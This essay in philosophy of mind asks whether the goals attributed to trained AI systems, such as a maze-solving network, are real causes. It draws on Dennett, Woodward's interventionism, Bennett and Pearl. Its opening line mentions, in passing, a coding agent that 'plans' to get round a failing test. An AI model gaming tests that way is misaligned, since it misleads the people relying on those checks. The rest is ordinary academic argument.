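# Are the goals we attribute to trained AI systems real causes?

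## What is attributed, and what a causal unit is

An intentional attribution is a statement that a system believes, wants, intends or plans something. People make such statements about one another, animals and now AI systems, as when they say that a chatbot "wants" to please its user or a coding agent "plans" to get round a failing test. Engineers describe the same systems as long sequences of arithmetic, without mentioning wants or plans. Philosophers of mind and causation ask whether the goals in the first description cause anything, and they were debating this about thermostats and chess computers decades before present AI systems existed. The question also matters in practice, because anyone who uses a supposed goal to predict what a system will do in an unfamiliar setting is assuming that the goal will still produce behaviour there.

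### One network, two descriptions

Suppose a neural network (a program that computes outputs from inputs through layers of simple arithmetic) moves a marker up, down, left or right through mazes on a screen, each with a piece of cheese somewhere in it. Someone who watches a few hundred runs sees the marker avoid dead ends, take the shorter of two corridors and stop at the cheese, wherever it is. They would naturally say that the network is trying to reach the cheese.

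The other description starts with a picture of the maze, given as a list of numbers that stand for the colours of the squares. The network multiplies these numbers by its *weights*, adds up the products, sets any negative sums to zero and passes the results, called *activations*, to the next layer, which does much the same. The last layer produces four numbers, one for each direction, and the marker moves in the direction with the largest number. The activations change with every new picture, while the weights stay the same.

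Training begins with random weights, and at first the marker wanders. A training program runs the network through mazes and records a reward (the number 1, say) whenever the marker reaches the cheese. After each batch of runs, it adjusts every weight slightly to make the moves that led to reward more probable. After many adjustments, the network can solve mazes that were not in its training, and the engineers freeze the weights. From then on, the network receives only a picture, and the reward plays no part. The engineers wrote the rules for adjusting weights and giving rewards, but they did not write the method by which the finished network chooses a corridor, and they may not know what it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, makes the general point that people specify how models learn and not what they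 learn.

A *mechanistic description* accounts for a system's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and states. A complete one for the maze network is easy to get but nearly useless. Anyone with the file can read off every weight, compute every activation exactly and repeat a run without error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain what is missing using a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. People know essentially everything about the level of implementation, where the network is a series of matrix multiplications, but they don't know the level above, the algorithm that the multiplications carry out. The algorithm is harder to find in a large network. A real maze-solving network that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* has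 3.5 million parameters, and 32,768 activations at a single point halfway through.

Researchers therefore look for a shorter mechanistic description, in terms of *features* (patterns of activation that track something, such as the position of a wall) and *circuits* (connected features that do some job together). They have no agreed test for when they have found one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The full arithmetic and the shorter account both qualify in the loose sense, since both describe only what is inside the network, without mentioning wanting. "These activations are high at the square where the cheese is" describes what a part of the network tracks. Calling that part, or anything else in the network, a goal requires a further step.

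### The physical, design and intentional stances

The standard account of how one machine can be described in several ways comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considered a chess-playing computer and an opponent who has to predict its next move.

From the *physical stance*, the opponent predicts the machine's printed output by using its physical state and the laws of nature to trace the input energies through the circuits. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. People do take the physical stance when a machine breaks down, for example when they predict that nothing will happen because it is unplugged. From the *design stance*, the opponent assumes that every part, whatever it is made of, does its job and follows the program's instructions. This works as long as nothing malfunctions.

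An opponent who takes the *intentional stance* asks which move would be the most rational, given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information about the board, and expects that move. In 1971, Dennett thought that the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a player's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human opponent. But if a flaw in the program makes it undervalue bishops, reasoning about good chess will not reveal the blunders that follow. Dennett thought the choice of stance depends on the task. The opponent would use the intentional stance, someone improving the program would use the design stance, and a repairman would use the physical stance.

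A thermostat can also be described in all three ways, though the intentional description sounds faintly ridiculous. Physically, a strip of metal bends as the room cools and closes a contact. In design terms, the device switches the boiler on below a set temperature. Jonathan Bennett gives the intentional version in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*: at noon the thermostat noticed that the room had fallen below 65 degrees, wanted it back at 65, and closed the switch because it believed this would warm the room. The prediction is correct, but anyone who can see the metal strip can already make it. Bennett contrasts the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. These episodes may have no physiological feature in common that is absent from behaviour unrelated to food, but "it wants food" puts them under one heading. He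 calls this the unity condition. The thermostat does not meet it, because cold closes the switch in only one way.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the intentional stance as a method for predicting behaviour. We treat an object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. One objection is that this method fits everything. For example, we could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett replied that the method gives us no prediction about the lectern that we didn't already have. He held that anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

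The person watching the maze network has taken the intentional stance, much as we do with a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another (Dennett's example, from the 1971 paper). The design stance is harder to apply to a trained network than to a chess program of 1971, whose programmers could say what each routine was for. A trained network comes without such an account of its parts, and researchers who search for features and circuits are in effect trying to write one afterwards.

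Predicting a system's behaviour successfully from the intentional stance also doesn't show how the system works inside. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, retells Dennett's story of a woman, Mary, and two robots. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that model Mary's as closely as you like. The other, Sally, gives the same outputs as Ruth for the same inputs but computes them quite differently. The beliefs and desires that predict Mary's actions predict those of both robots equally well. Stich concludes that describing something in intentional terms commits us to nothing about its workings except that they produce the predicted sort of behaviour. It is therefore fair to ask whether the attributed desire causes any of that behaviour, and answering requires a definition of "cause".

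### Causal variables and interventions

The most used definition of a cause in this debate comes from the philosopher James Woodward. It applies to *causal variables*, which are quantities with two or more possible values that each count as one item in a causal model, such as a switch that is on or off, a temperature, or a dose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the guiding idea as that causes are handles for manipulating their effects. In Eronen's version, from *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, X is a cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some intervention on X would change the value of Y (or its probability) while all the other variables in V that are not on the path from X to Y stay fixed.

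An *intervention* is a change to X that affects Y only through X. It must completely override whatever normally sets X, and it must not be correlated with any other cause of Y. Giving a patient a pill may affect recovery other than through the drug, because being given a pill can also cheer the patient up. Drug trials use placebos for this reason.

Eronen uses penicillin as an example. A is 1 if a patient with a staphylococcal infection receives the drug and 0 if not, and R is 1 if the patient recovers within two weeks and 0 if not. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, and if more of those with A = 1 recover, A causes R.

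Why go to the trouble of intervening? Suppose that another drug does nothing at all, but that doctors give it mostly to people who are only mildly ill. Mild cases recover nine times in ten and severe cases four times in ten, with or without it. There are as many treated patients as untreated ones, and mild cases make up 80 per cent of the treated and 20 per cent of the untreated. Then 80 per cent of the treated recover (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) and only 50 per cent of the untreated (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4). Anyone who wants to forecast recoveries should certainly look at who got the drug. Now let a coin decide who gets it. Half of each group will be mild cases, and 65 per cent of each group will recover. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference, in which "do" marks a value that an intervention has set:

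P(R = 1 | A = 1) = 0.80, but P(R = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(R = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.65.

Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether an attributed goal could be like this second drug and predict behaviour well without causing it.

The definition does not require that a human carry out the intervention, or even be able to. A natural process counts as an intervention if it has the right causal structure. But the definition refers to a set V, and someone has to choose what goes in it.

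### The goal, and the thing that has it

A *causal unit* is something we can single out as one cause. It may be a state, such as a goal, or a whole system, such as an agent. The sentence "the network turned left because it wanted the cheese" involves a claim about each, and people tend to conflate them. The first claim is that a state, the wanting, made a difference to the turn. The second, which is assumed rather than stated, is that "it" refers to one thing, with an inside and an outside, that wanted the cheese and turned left.

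We can start with the wanting. Suppose the maze also contains a bottle of water, and at one fork the cheese is to the left and the water to the right. Let G be a variable with the value 1 if the network's goal is the cheese and 0 if it is the water. Suppose also that an engineer finds a group of activations that always show one pattern when the marker heads for the cheese, and that she can overwrite them with another pattern without changing the picture or the weights. When she does, the marker turns right instead of left, and the same happens in many other mazes. If those activations deserve to count as the goal, then G causes the turn by Woodward's definition. G also passes the test that List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies to the mental states of both people and machines, which requires that the action would not occur without the state and that, with the state, it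 would also occur in other, similar circumstances.

The experiment does not settle whether to call the goal "the cheese" or "the yellow thing", because both descriptions fit these mazes equally well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)*, a critique of attempts to measure goals in AI agents, holds that intentional attribution is pluralistic and depends on context. Under either description, something in the network has two settings, and the difference between them makes the difference between the agent going left and going right.

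The goal of reaching the cheese could belong to any of several things. The imagined network turns one picture into one move and keeps no memory between pictures. It can make a forty-step journey to the cheese only because the maze program redraws the picture after each move and feeds it back in. If trying to reach the cheese lasts for all forty steps, then perhaps the thing that tries includes the maze program, which stores the marker's position. Or perhaps the thing that tries is the file of weights. In that case, when two hundred copies run in two hundred mazes, one thing is trying to reach two hundred pieces of cheese. We could also count each running copy, or *instance*, as a separate thing. Whichever we choose, the marker still turns right when the engineer overwrites the activations. So the goal may be a cause even though it remains open which of these things has it.

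The reverse can also happen. The robot Sally has one body and one program, so it is clear where the robot ends, but it is an open question whether any state inside it corresponds to Mary's desires.

List argues that goal states can be causes, then separately asks whether the computer, the software or something else would have free will if a computer ran a suitable AI program. He answers that the whole AI system would, in the way that a person has free will and a brain does not. He thereby picks a level of description but does not say where the whole system ends, which is the harder part in the maze case.

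Drawing the boundary as wide as possible does not avoid the problem either. Pearl remarked, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if a model includes the whole universe, nothing remains outside it to intervene, so interventions disappear and causality disappears with them. Other philosophers dispute this, but if Pearl is right, every causal claim presupposes a boundary between the system under study and its surroundings.

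### The two positions

In a 1991 footnote that Eronen quotes, Dennett holds that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right sort has found a causal power. On this view, if "it wants the cheese" predicts the maze network's moves well enough, the wanting is a real cause of them. Such a pattern, which Dennett calls a *real pattern*, exists in the behaviour whether or not anyone looks for it.

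According to the rival position, the *stipulation view*, what counts as one causal unit depends on the describer's choices as well as on the world. Under one set of choices about variables and boundaries (a *frame*), the maze network is an agent whose goal moves the marker, but another frame fits the same facts and contains no such agent or goal.

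## Dennett's argument that a predictive pattern is a cause

Dennett took about ten years to reach the claim that a predictive pattern is a causal power. For part of that time, many of his readers thought his view gave beliefs and desires no causal role.

### Objective, but visible from only one stance

*True Believers* starts from two common views of belief. On one, believing that there is milk in the fridge is like having a virus, a fact about a person's insides that others can only make good guesses about. On the other, it is like having style, and whether someone has the belief depends on the interests of the person asking. Dennett takes something from each view. He holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that only someone who takes the intentional stance can discern it, and that only the stance's success in prediction can confirm it. On his account, to be a believer is simply to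 be a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity.

Robert Nozick had raised a difficulty for this. He imagined Martians who understand us as well as engineers understand thermostats. They could calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and would not need to attribute beliefs to anyone, so we might be believers only to observers as limited as ourselves. Dennett replied with the case of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the dial and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But many other finger movements and vibrations, by many other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern, even if they predict every movement correctly.

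This reply is about causation, though Dennett did not present it that way in 1981. It concerns what would have happened if the broker had placed the same order in another way or placed a different order.

Dennett also separated two claims that people tend to merge. The first is that human behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires, and he thought the evidence for this was beyond doubt. The second is that a similar pattern inside the brain, with a separate internal state for each belief, produces the outward one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a strong version of the second claim, in which beliefs are formulae in a "language of thought". Dennett expected some loose version of the second claim to be correct but thought it could easily be false. He held that the outward pattern would be just as real if it were.

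### Beliefs as centres of gravity

For Dennett, a belief need not be an item in the head. In the essays of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he developed the view that beliefs are abstract objects, rather like centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in its middle, where there is nothing to touch or weigh, but anyone who wants to know whether the ring will topple off a ledge has to know where that point is.

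Two critics of the comparison disagreed about whether centres of gravity are real. Peter Smith thought they were useful fictions, since it is strictly false that the earth and the moon attract each other as two points. Fred Dretske thought they were perfectly real, because the combined force does act through a point. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied that the general question of whether abstract objects exist matters little, because anyone can define one. He defined "Dennett's lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. It exists in the same sense as a centre of gravity, but it has no use. He argued that centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help us represent real forces.

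That still leaves the problem of whether beliefs are causes. When a ring topples, gravity pulls on every part of the metal, but the ring's centre of gravity, the point in the middle, pulls on nothing. If beliefs are like that point, they summarise what a body is disposed to do, while neurons cause its behaviour. Eronen reads *The Intentional Stance* as accepting this, and cites six publications that press the objection. If something has no causal powers, its presence or absence makes no difference, so it is hard to see why we should call it real.

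Dennett had made matters worse by describing his view as "instrumentalism", which suggested that beliefs are only a device for making predictions. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to regard the word as a tactical error. Dennett had always rejected the claim that the internal causes of behaviour divide up in roughly the way that beliefs and desires do. Someone can reject that claim and still hold that beliefs are causes, but they must explain how an abstract pattern could cause anything.

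### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* begins that account with six pictures of black and white dots, which Dennett calls frames. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. It also adds a different amount of noise to each frame by printing some of the dots in the wrong colour. The bars are obvious in the cleanest frame, but nobody could tell from the noisiest that there had been any.

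To decide whether the pattern of bars is really there, Dennett asks how many bits (yes-or-no answers) someone would need to send a frame exactly to another person. Sending the colour of every dot in turn always works, and takes 900 bits. A clean frame can be sent with a shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, ...". The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Building on this definition, Dennett says that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list.

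He does not work out the lengths, but it is easy to do so. A position among 900 dots takes 10 bits to write down, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Listing the positions of the wrong dots is therefore cheap when there are 9 of them and hopeless when there are 225. A better code exploits the fact that wrong dots are rarer than right ones. If each dot is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the best code needs on average

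900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

| Share of dots that are wrong | Number of exceptions | Bits to list their positions | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

The sender also has to describe the bars, but that takes only a few dozen bits. At 25 per cent noise, the description is still slightly shorter than 900 bits, so the bars are real. At 50 per cent, the colours are random, so describing the bars saves nothing.

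On this criterion, whether a pattern is real does not depend on whether anyone can see it. If we write each group of four dots in a frame as a symbol, we can no longer see the bars, although the data are the same. Creatures with other senses might spot patterns in the frames that we cannot. Dennett holds that such a pattern exists even if nobody ever writes down the shorter description. Giving each frame a one-letter name does not meet the criterion, because a naming system has to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, and its longest names would run to 900 bits.

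A pattern can also come from a messy process. Dennett produced a second set of frames from clusters of black dots with no clear edges. He repeatedly placed a three-dot window at random on the picture and recoloured the dots in it to match the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, though there was never an instruction to print bars. He thinks beliefs may look sharply defined for a similar reason, because we report them in separate words, while what goes on in the brain is nothing like a list of sentences.

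The criterion applies to describing data one already has. Dennett connects it to prediction by treating each frame as a window on a larger world, where people can bet on further data. Someone who knows about the bars, and allows for the noise when setting the odds, will do better than chance. Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see everywhere.

### Gliders that no cell contains

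Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and one rule determines each cell's next state from its eight neighbours. If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell will be on. If exactly two are on, it will stay as it is. Otherwise it will be off.

In one simple pattern, three cells in a horizontal row are "on". The middle one has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, which turns back into a row at the next tick.

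Another arrangement, the *glider*, has five cells. After four ticks, the same shape reappears one cell further down and one cell to the right. Anyone who knows this can predict that after 400 ticks the glider will be 100 cells further down and 100 to the right, without applying the rule to a single cell. Yet gliders are not part of the rule, and nothing in the grid moves, because cells only turn on and off in place. A shape called an *eater* can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself, which is another regularity that does not appear in the rule for single cells. Unlike that rule, these regularities have exceptions, because stray debris can break a glider.

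Players have proved that gliders and eaters can form the parts of a universal computer. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across at one millimetre per cell. Suppose that this computer plays chess against itself. Someone who predicts what happens next by applying the rule has to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Anyone who knows that the computer is playing chess can instead work out White's best move and predict that White will make it, which will usually be right if the program plays well.

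Unlike a brain, the Game of Life is fully visible, and its rule predicts every cell perfectly, so we don't need the chess pattern to make up for missing facts. Dennett takes this to show that a pattern can be real even when a complete lower-level account exists. We have much the same kind of account for the maze network.

### From prediction to causation

Some readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* still concluded that beliefs, on this account, were *epiphenomena*, by-products that have causes but no effects. Dennett replied, in the footnote mentioned above, that their notion of causation was too simple. He described the "causal power" that comes with a predictive pattern as a difference in the world that makes a later difference, which people can test for by manipulating variables in the usual ways. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New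 York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changes in what readers take the sign to mean predict the size of the crowd much better than changes in the colour of its lettering.

A barometer shows what is wrong with the step from "predicts" to "causes". Imagine a town that has storms on 200 days out of 1,000. The barometer falls on 200 evenings, and a storm follows on 175 of them, while the other 25 storms come without warning. By the formula above, a record of which days had storms takes about 722 bits. Someone who already has the barometer readings can write "a storm whenever it fell the evening before" and list the 50 exceptions, which takes about 286. The pattern is real by Dennett's criterion, and anyone who bets on it will make money. But a person who pushes the needle down by hand will not bring on a storm:

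P(storm | needle falls) = 0.875, but P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.20.

Low air pressure both moves the barometer's needle and brings the storm. The pattern is evidence that something has causal power, but not that the needle does. A defender of Dennett could reply that he meant only regularities that natural selection or good design keeps in place, since the footnote belongs to a passage about those, but this restriction does not help much. A chess player may rub his ear whenever he is about to sacrifice a piece. His opponent can use this to predict the sacrifice, but stopping him from rubbing his ear will not prevent it.

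The footnote is defensible only because its second half appeals to manipulation. If someone changes what passers-by believe about the lunch, changes nothing else that affects where they eat, and finds that the crowd changes, then the belief is a cause by Woodward's definition. But in that case the experiment shows that the belief is a cause, and the predictive success was only a reason to run the experiment.

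Eronen complains that Dennett never tied the footnote to any theory of causation, and he fills the gap roughly as follows. Jim says that he is going to get a cup of coffee, and Jane predicts that he will walk to the kitchen. She also understands Jim well enough to predict that he would go to the cafeteria instead if he believed the pot was empty. So it seems very plausible that changing his belief would change where he goes. Psychologists change people's beliefs in experiments on false memory. They show people a video of a pickpocket in a black hat, later tell some of them that the hat was red, and find that those people tend to report a red hat. With random assignment and large enough groups, the best explanation is that the misinformation changed a belief and the belief changed the report.

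Eronen is more careful than Dennett. He claims only that states we attribute from the intentional stance could be causes, not that successful prediction implies causation, and he leaves it to experiments to find out which of them are. He also has to modify Woodward's definition to meet an argument by the philosopher Michael Baumgartner. Baumgartner argues that beliefs cannot count as causes because nobody can change a belief while holding the whole brain state fixed.

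### Two black boxes

Dennett's longer answer to the charge of epiphenomenalism is a fable that began as an impromptu response to a talk by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim at Harvard in November 1990. Dennett (1992) tells it in *Two Black Boxes* as follows.

A long copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*. Box B has a red, a green and an amber light. The red light flashes whenever anyone presses *a*, and the green light flashes whenever anyone presses *b*. The amber light never seems to flash. Scientists run a few billion trials and find no exception. Cutting the wire stops the effect, so they expect the wire to carry a simple signal, such as a low voltage for red and a high voltage for green.

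Instead, the scientists find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits down the wire. Box B contains an ordinary computer with a huge program and a huge database. Each string that arrives sets off a few billion operations, and then a light flashes. The scientists can trace every step, and none is mysterious. If they send in the same string again, the same light flashes, although the program nearly always passes through different states on the way because it stores a copy of every input. The amber light nearly always flashes when they alter a string from box A, even by one bit, or send in a string they made up at random.

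By now they can fully explain the causes of every flash they have examined, but they still cannot say which light a new string will turn on without running it through the box. Box A does not help them. It contains another computer, of a different make, which reads a clock at each press and uses the time to select which parts of its program to run, so the strings hardly ever repeat. Yet the strings from button *a* still turn on the red light, except about once in a billion trials, when one turns on the wrong light.

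Then the two programmers who built the boxes arrive. Al had spent years filling his computer with true statements on subjects such as baseball and biology, along with rules for deriving more. Bo had done the same on his own machine, in a different internal language. They later connected the two machines as a toy. Button *a* makes Al's computer choose or derive a true statement and send it in English, using the standard code for letters. Bo's computer translates the sentence and lights the red lamp if the sentence is true according to its own database. Button *b* sends a false statement, which lights the green lamp. The amber lamp lights when the string is not a proper English sentence. Changing a single bit nearly always lights the amber lamp because it effectively introduces a typing error.

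The problem that the scientists could not solve is now easy. "Houses are bigger than peanuts" turns on the red light, "New York is the capital of Spain" turns on the green one, and anyone can write as many more such sentences as they like.

The journal reprint of *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 2010) keeps his note that the story is his reply to readers who found epiphenomenalism in *Real Patterns*. The story answers them better than the footnote does. The scientists' trace explained each flash but did not show what the strings that lit the red light had in common, so they could not use it to make a new one. People can use the description in terms of meaning to choose a sentence that produces the light they want, whereas they cannot use a barometer to control the weather.

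The fable is less clear about which property causes the red light to turn on. Al and Bo say that red strings are truths, but some characters point out that a few of the "facts" in the databases have since proved false. We can use Woodward's definition to test whether truth is the cause. Suppose that a country moves its capital and nobody updates box B. The sentence that names the old capital is now false, but it still turns on the red light. If Bo changes the entry and the capital stays where it was, the light changes. So the state of the database is the cause, and truth predicts the light only because Bo took care to enter truths. The characters reach a similar result when they redefine "red" as a fairly short English expression of something that box B "believes". Some quibble with this definition too, but Al and Bo reply that nobody has a better one.

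Dennett also has some doubters object that the link between button and light is regular but not causal. Others answer that pressing *a* causes the red flash as surely as turning a key starts a car, however indirect the mechanism. This seems right, and in each case the scientists can trace the whole path from button to lamp.

Another group says that red and green are really *syntactic* properties, which depend on how the bits are arranged and not on what they mean. A computer can respond only to arrangements, so some such property must exist. Dennett agrees that it exists, but calls it "godforsaken and utterly inscrutable". He challenges the objectors to state it in a compact form that would let someone produce new examples. They could say "whatever makes the program in box B light the red lamp", but anyone using that description would have to run the program. He adds that nobody can state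 a simple physical property shared by all spoken English *r* sounds, or by all red things.

An opponent could accept all of this and still insist that the arrangement is the cause, and that our need for a shorter description is a fact about us. The fable does not refute that position, but it shows that anyone who holds it must also say that what a speaker means never affects what a listener does, since the listener's brain responds to the physical form of the sounds.

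The last group grants that the description in terms of meaning works but says that the meaning is only "as if", since the boxes do not understand anything. Al and Bo ask whether the meaning would be real if they had sat in the boxes and followed the same scheme by hand. Some of the doubters say that the programmers were in the boxes in a sense, through the databases they had built. Dennett thinks that having Al and Bo inside would make no important difference, because Bo's brain is also a device that responds to the form of its inputs. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that human understanding has some further source. The dispute matters less to the question of causes than it seems to, because changing the database entry changes the light whether or not we call the entry a belief.

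The programmers can explain the boxes because they chose the language and entered the facts. Nobody can explain a trained network that way, so anyone who proposes an account of what its activations mean has to test it on new inputs, as the scientists could have tested "red means true" by writing new strings.

### What an intentional concept has to unify

The scientists could find nothing in the bits that all red strings have in common, but the strings do share the description "box B believes this". Jonathan Bennett wanted to make this kind of contrast a condition on all talk of beliefs and desires. He asks why we should ever explain an animal's behavior by what it wants when the chemical explanation of the same movement is deeper and more exact. One possible justification is that we don't know the chemistry. Dennett sometimes relies on this, and at other times writes as if no justification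 were needed because anyone may take any stance. Bennett thinks the right answer is his unity condition, which requires the concept to bring together episodes that are otherwise disparate.

He gives the example of a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of input always produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing to the explanation. When an animal seeks food in many ways, the situations it responds to may have nothing in common except that it can do something to get food, and its movements may have nothing in common except that they get it food.

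This is still too simple, because animals make mistakes. A frog may snap at a scrap of bark that looks like a fly. Bennett therefore considers situations that would seem similar to the animal but in which food really is available. The animal counts as seeking food if its movement would probably have gotten it food in those situations.

The same reasoning helps to decide what an animal wants. A monkey that gives an alarm cry might want the others to climb trees, or it might want them to believe that a leopard is near. If it cries only when climbing a tree is the right response, the first, simpler explanation is enough. The richer explanation becomes reasonable if the monkey also cries when the others could use the information in different ways, and the occasions have only the usefulness of the information in common. For the maze network, the condition would be that the pictures in which it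 turns left have nothing in common except that the cheese lies that way.

Bennett thinks that Dennett often relies on something like this condition but never makes it a rule, and that talk of a "stance" makes Dennett sound more permissive than he is. The condition improves on the compression criterion, which admits anything regular, including thermostats and barometers. It gives us a reason to treat "wants food" as one variable, which an experimenter can then try to change, but it does not establish causation. Bennett allows that each episode, taken separately, has a chemical explanation that is better in most respects.

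### When two interpretations fit equally well

Nothing so far guarantees that only one set of beliefs and desires will fit a given system. In *True Believers*, Dennett accepted that two sets might predict a person's behavior about equally well, and better than any others. He thought the possibility negligible in practice, because people are so complicated that a second set would be very unlikely to fit equally well. In a note, he credits John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, with comparing this to code-breaking, where a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions.

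Dennett gave the possibility more weight in *Real Patterns*. He imagines Brown and Jones each interpreting the beliefs and desires of a woman named Ella. Their accounts agree in outline but not in every detail, and each man makes some mistakes, which he attributes to noise. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett says that even if she does, Brown need not have been right about her all along. On other occasions Jones was right and Brown was wrong, and their successes and failures may not help either of them improve his account. A closer look at Ella in the last seconds would have favoured Brown, but he and Jones would then have been using the design stance or the physical stance.

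Donald Davidson, who also accepted that interpretation is indeterminate, had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement. Both scales give the same prediction about whether a pond will freeze, but Brown and Jones make different predictions about whether Ella will live. Dennett holds that one person's life can contain two different, equally real patterns, with no deeper fact to settle which of them gives her actual beliefs. The observer then chooses between them on practical grounds. Bennett agrees that where no evidence could decide between two beliefs, there is no hidden fact about which one the animal has.

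This creates a difficulty for the footnote. If every predictive pattern of the right sort is a causal power, then the desire Brown attributes to Ella and the different one Jones attributes to her both cause what she does. Manipulation may reduce the difficulty, since the two accounts will sometimes disagree about what would change her mind, and someone could test their predictions. But Dennett's argument about bets also applies to experiments. Each account might predict some results correctly and others incorrectly, with neither more accurate overall.

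He had made the same point about machines in an earlier essay, "The Abilities of Men and Machines". In it, two people agree exactly about what a device will do but think it is running different programs. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says that the question of which program the device is really running has no answer.

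## Dennett on brains, people, groups and machines as controllers

Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella wants, but both assume that there is one Ella who wants it. In his later work, Dennett singles out whole systems such as people because, unlike most causes, they control things.

### Causing and controlling

Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, argues that causation and control are different. A controller does cause what it controls, but most causes don't control anything. To control a thing, a system has to receive feedback about what the thing is doing and use that feedback to adjust what the system does next.

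Dennett contrasts a rifle bullet with a vehicle under remote control. A marksman causes the bullet's path, but once the bullet leaves the barrel that path is *ballistic*, meaning that nothing steers it, and the marksman can't correct it if a gust of wind catches the bullet. The operator of a drone can see on a screen where the drone is and correct its course. Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second towards a tower a kilometre away, and the wind carries it one metre sideways every second. If nobody steers, it will miss the tower by 100 metres. An operator who brings it back onto the line every five seconds will keep it within about five metres of that line.

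Dennett uses the distinction in the debate about free will. The philosopher Gregg Caruso had argued that the way we are is ultimately the result of factors beyond our control. *Moral Responsibility* (2022) quotes Dennett's reply that our past does not control us either. To do so, it would have to monitor our behaviour and adjust its interventions, which Dennett considers nonsense.

The same goes for the maze network's training. The training program controlled how the network developed only until the engineers froze the weights. It helped cause every later move without controlling any of them. The network controls the marker in Dennett's sense, because each new picture shows where the last move left the marker.

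This leaves open whether a brain is a real causal unit or only a useful place to draw a boundary. Feedback is a fact about the world, and anyone can test for it by cutting the drone's radio link and seeing whether the drone still corrects for the wind. But the feedback loop runs through the camera, the radio, the screen and the operator's eyes, brain and hands, and a cut at any of these points would stop the corrections. We could therefore call the brain the controller, or the operator, or the operator together with the panel.

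Whether one thing controls another also depends on the timescale. A marksman cannot steer a bullet once he has fired it, but he can see where it landed and adjust his aim for the next one, so he controls where a series of shots falls.

A brain takes part in many feedback loops, most of which run out through the muscles and back through the senses. This makes it a much better candidate for the controller than a person's past or their elbow, but not a better candidate than the whole person. Dennett's lecture describes free will as an ability to control *oneself*.

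Being a controller also requires little. In the abstract of his *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett attributes a simple form of self-control to bacteria, oak trees and ants. He says it requires sensitivity to what matters to them but nothing like consciousness, unless we want to call automatic elevators conscious.

### A brain without a supervisor

Even if control needs a controller, Dennett thinks it is a mistake to look for one inside the brain. A drone has a control panel with someone sitting at it, but the brain has no "Cartesian Theater", his name for an inner stage where everything comes together for someone to watch. In the Amherst lecture, he argues that feedback loops have to do the controlling.

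In an interview with Tufts Now (2020), Dennett described the size of a controller's job in terms of degrees of freedom, the independent ways something can vary. He said a robot arm may have one or five, while a person has millions because people also have to control what they think about next. Traditional AI programs had a controller at the top that assigned tasks, but Dennett said the brain does not work that way.

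Dennett's favourite comparison is with termites, and *Saving the Baby* (Ismael, 2006) quotes a passage on them that he wrote with the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. A termite colony builds elaborate mounds, gets to know its territory and sends out raiding parties, yet all of this results from individual termites going about their own business, "quite uninfluenced by any master-plan". Dennett and Humphrey hold that most systems that appear to have a central controller do not have one, even if it is useful to describe them as though they did.

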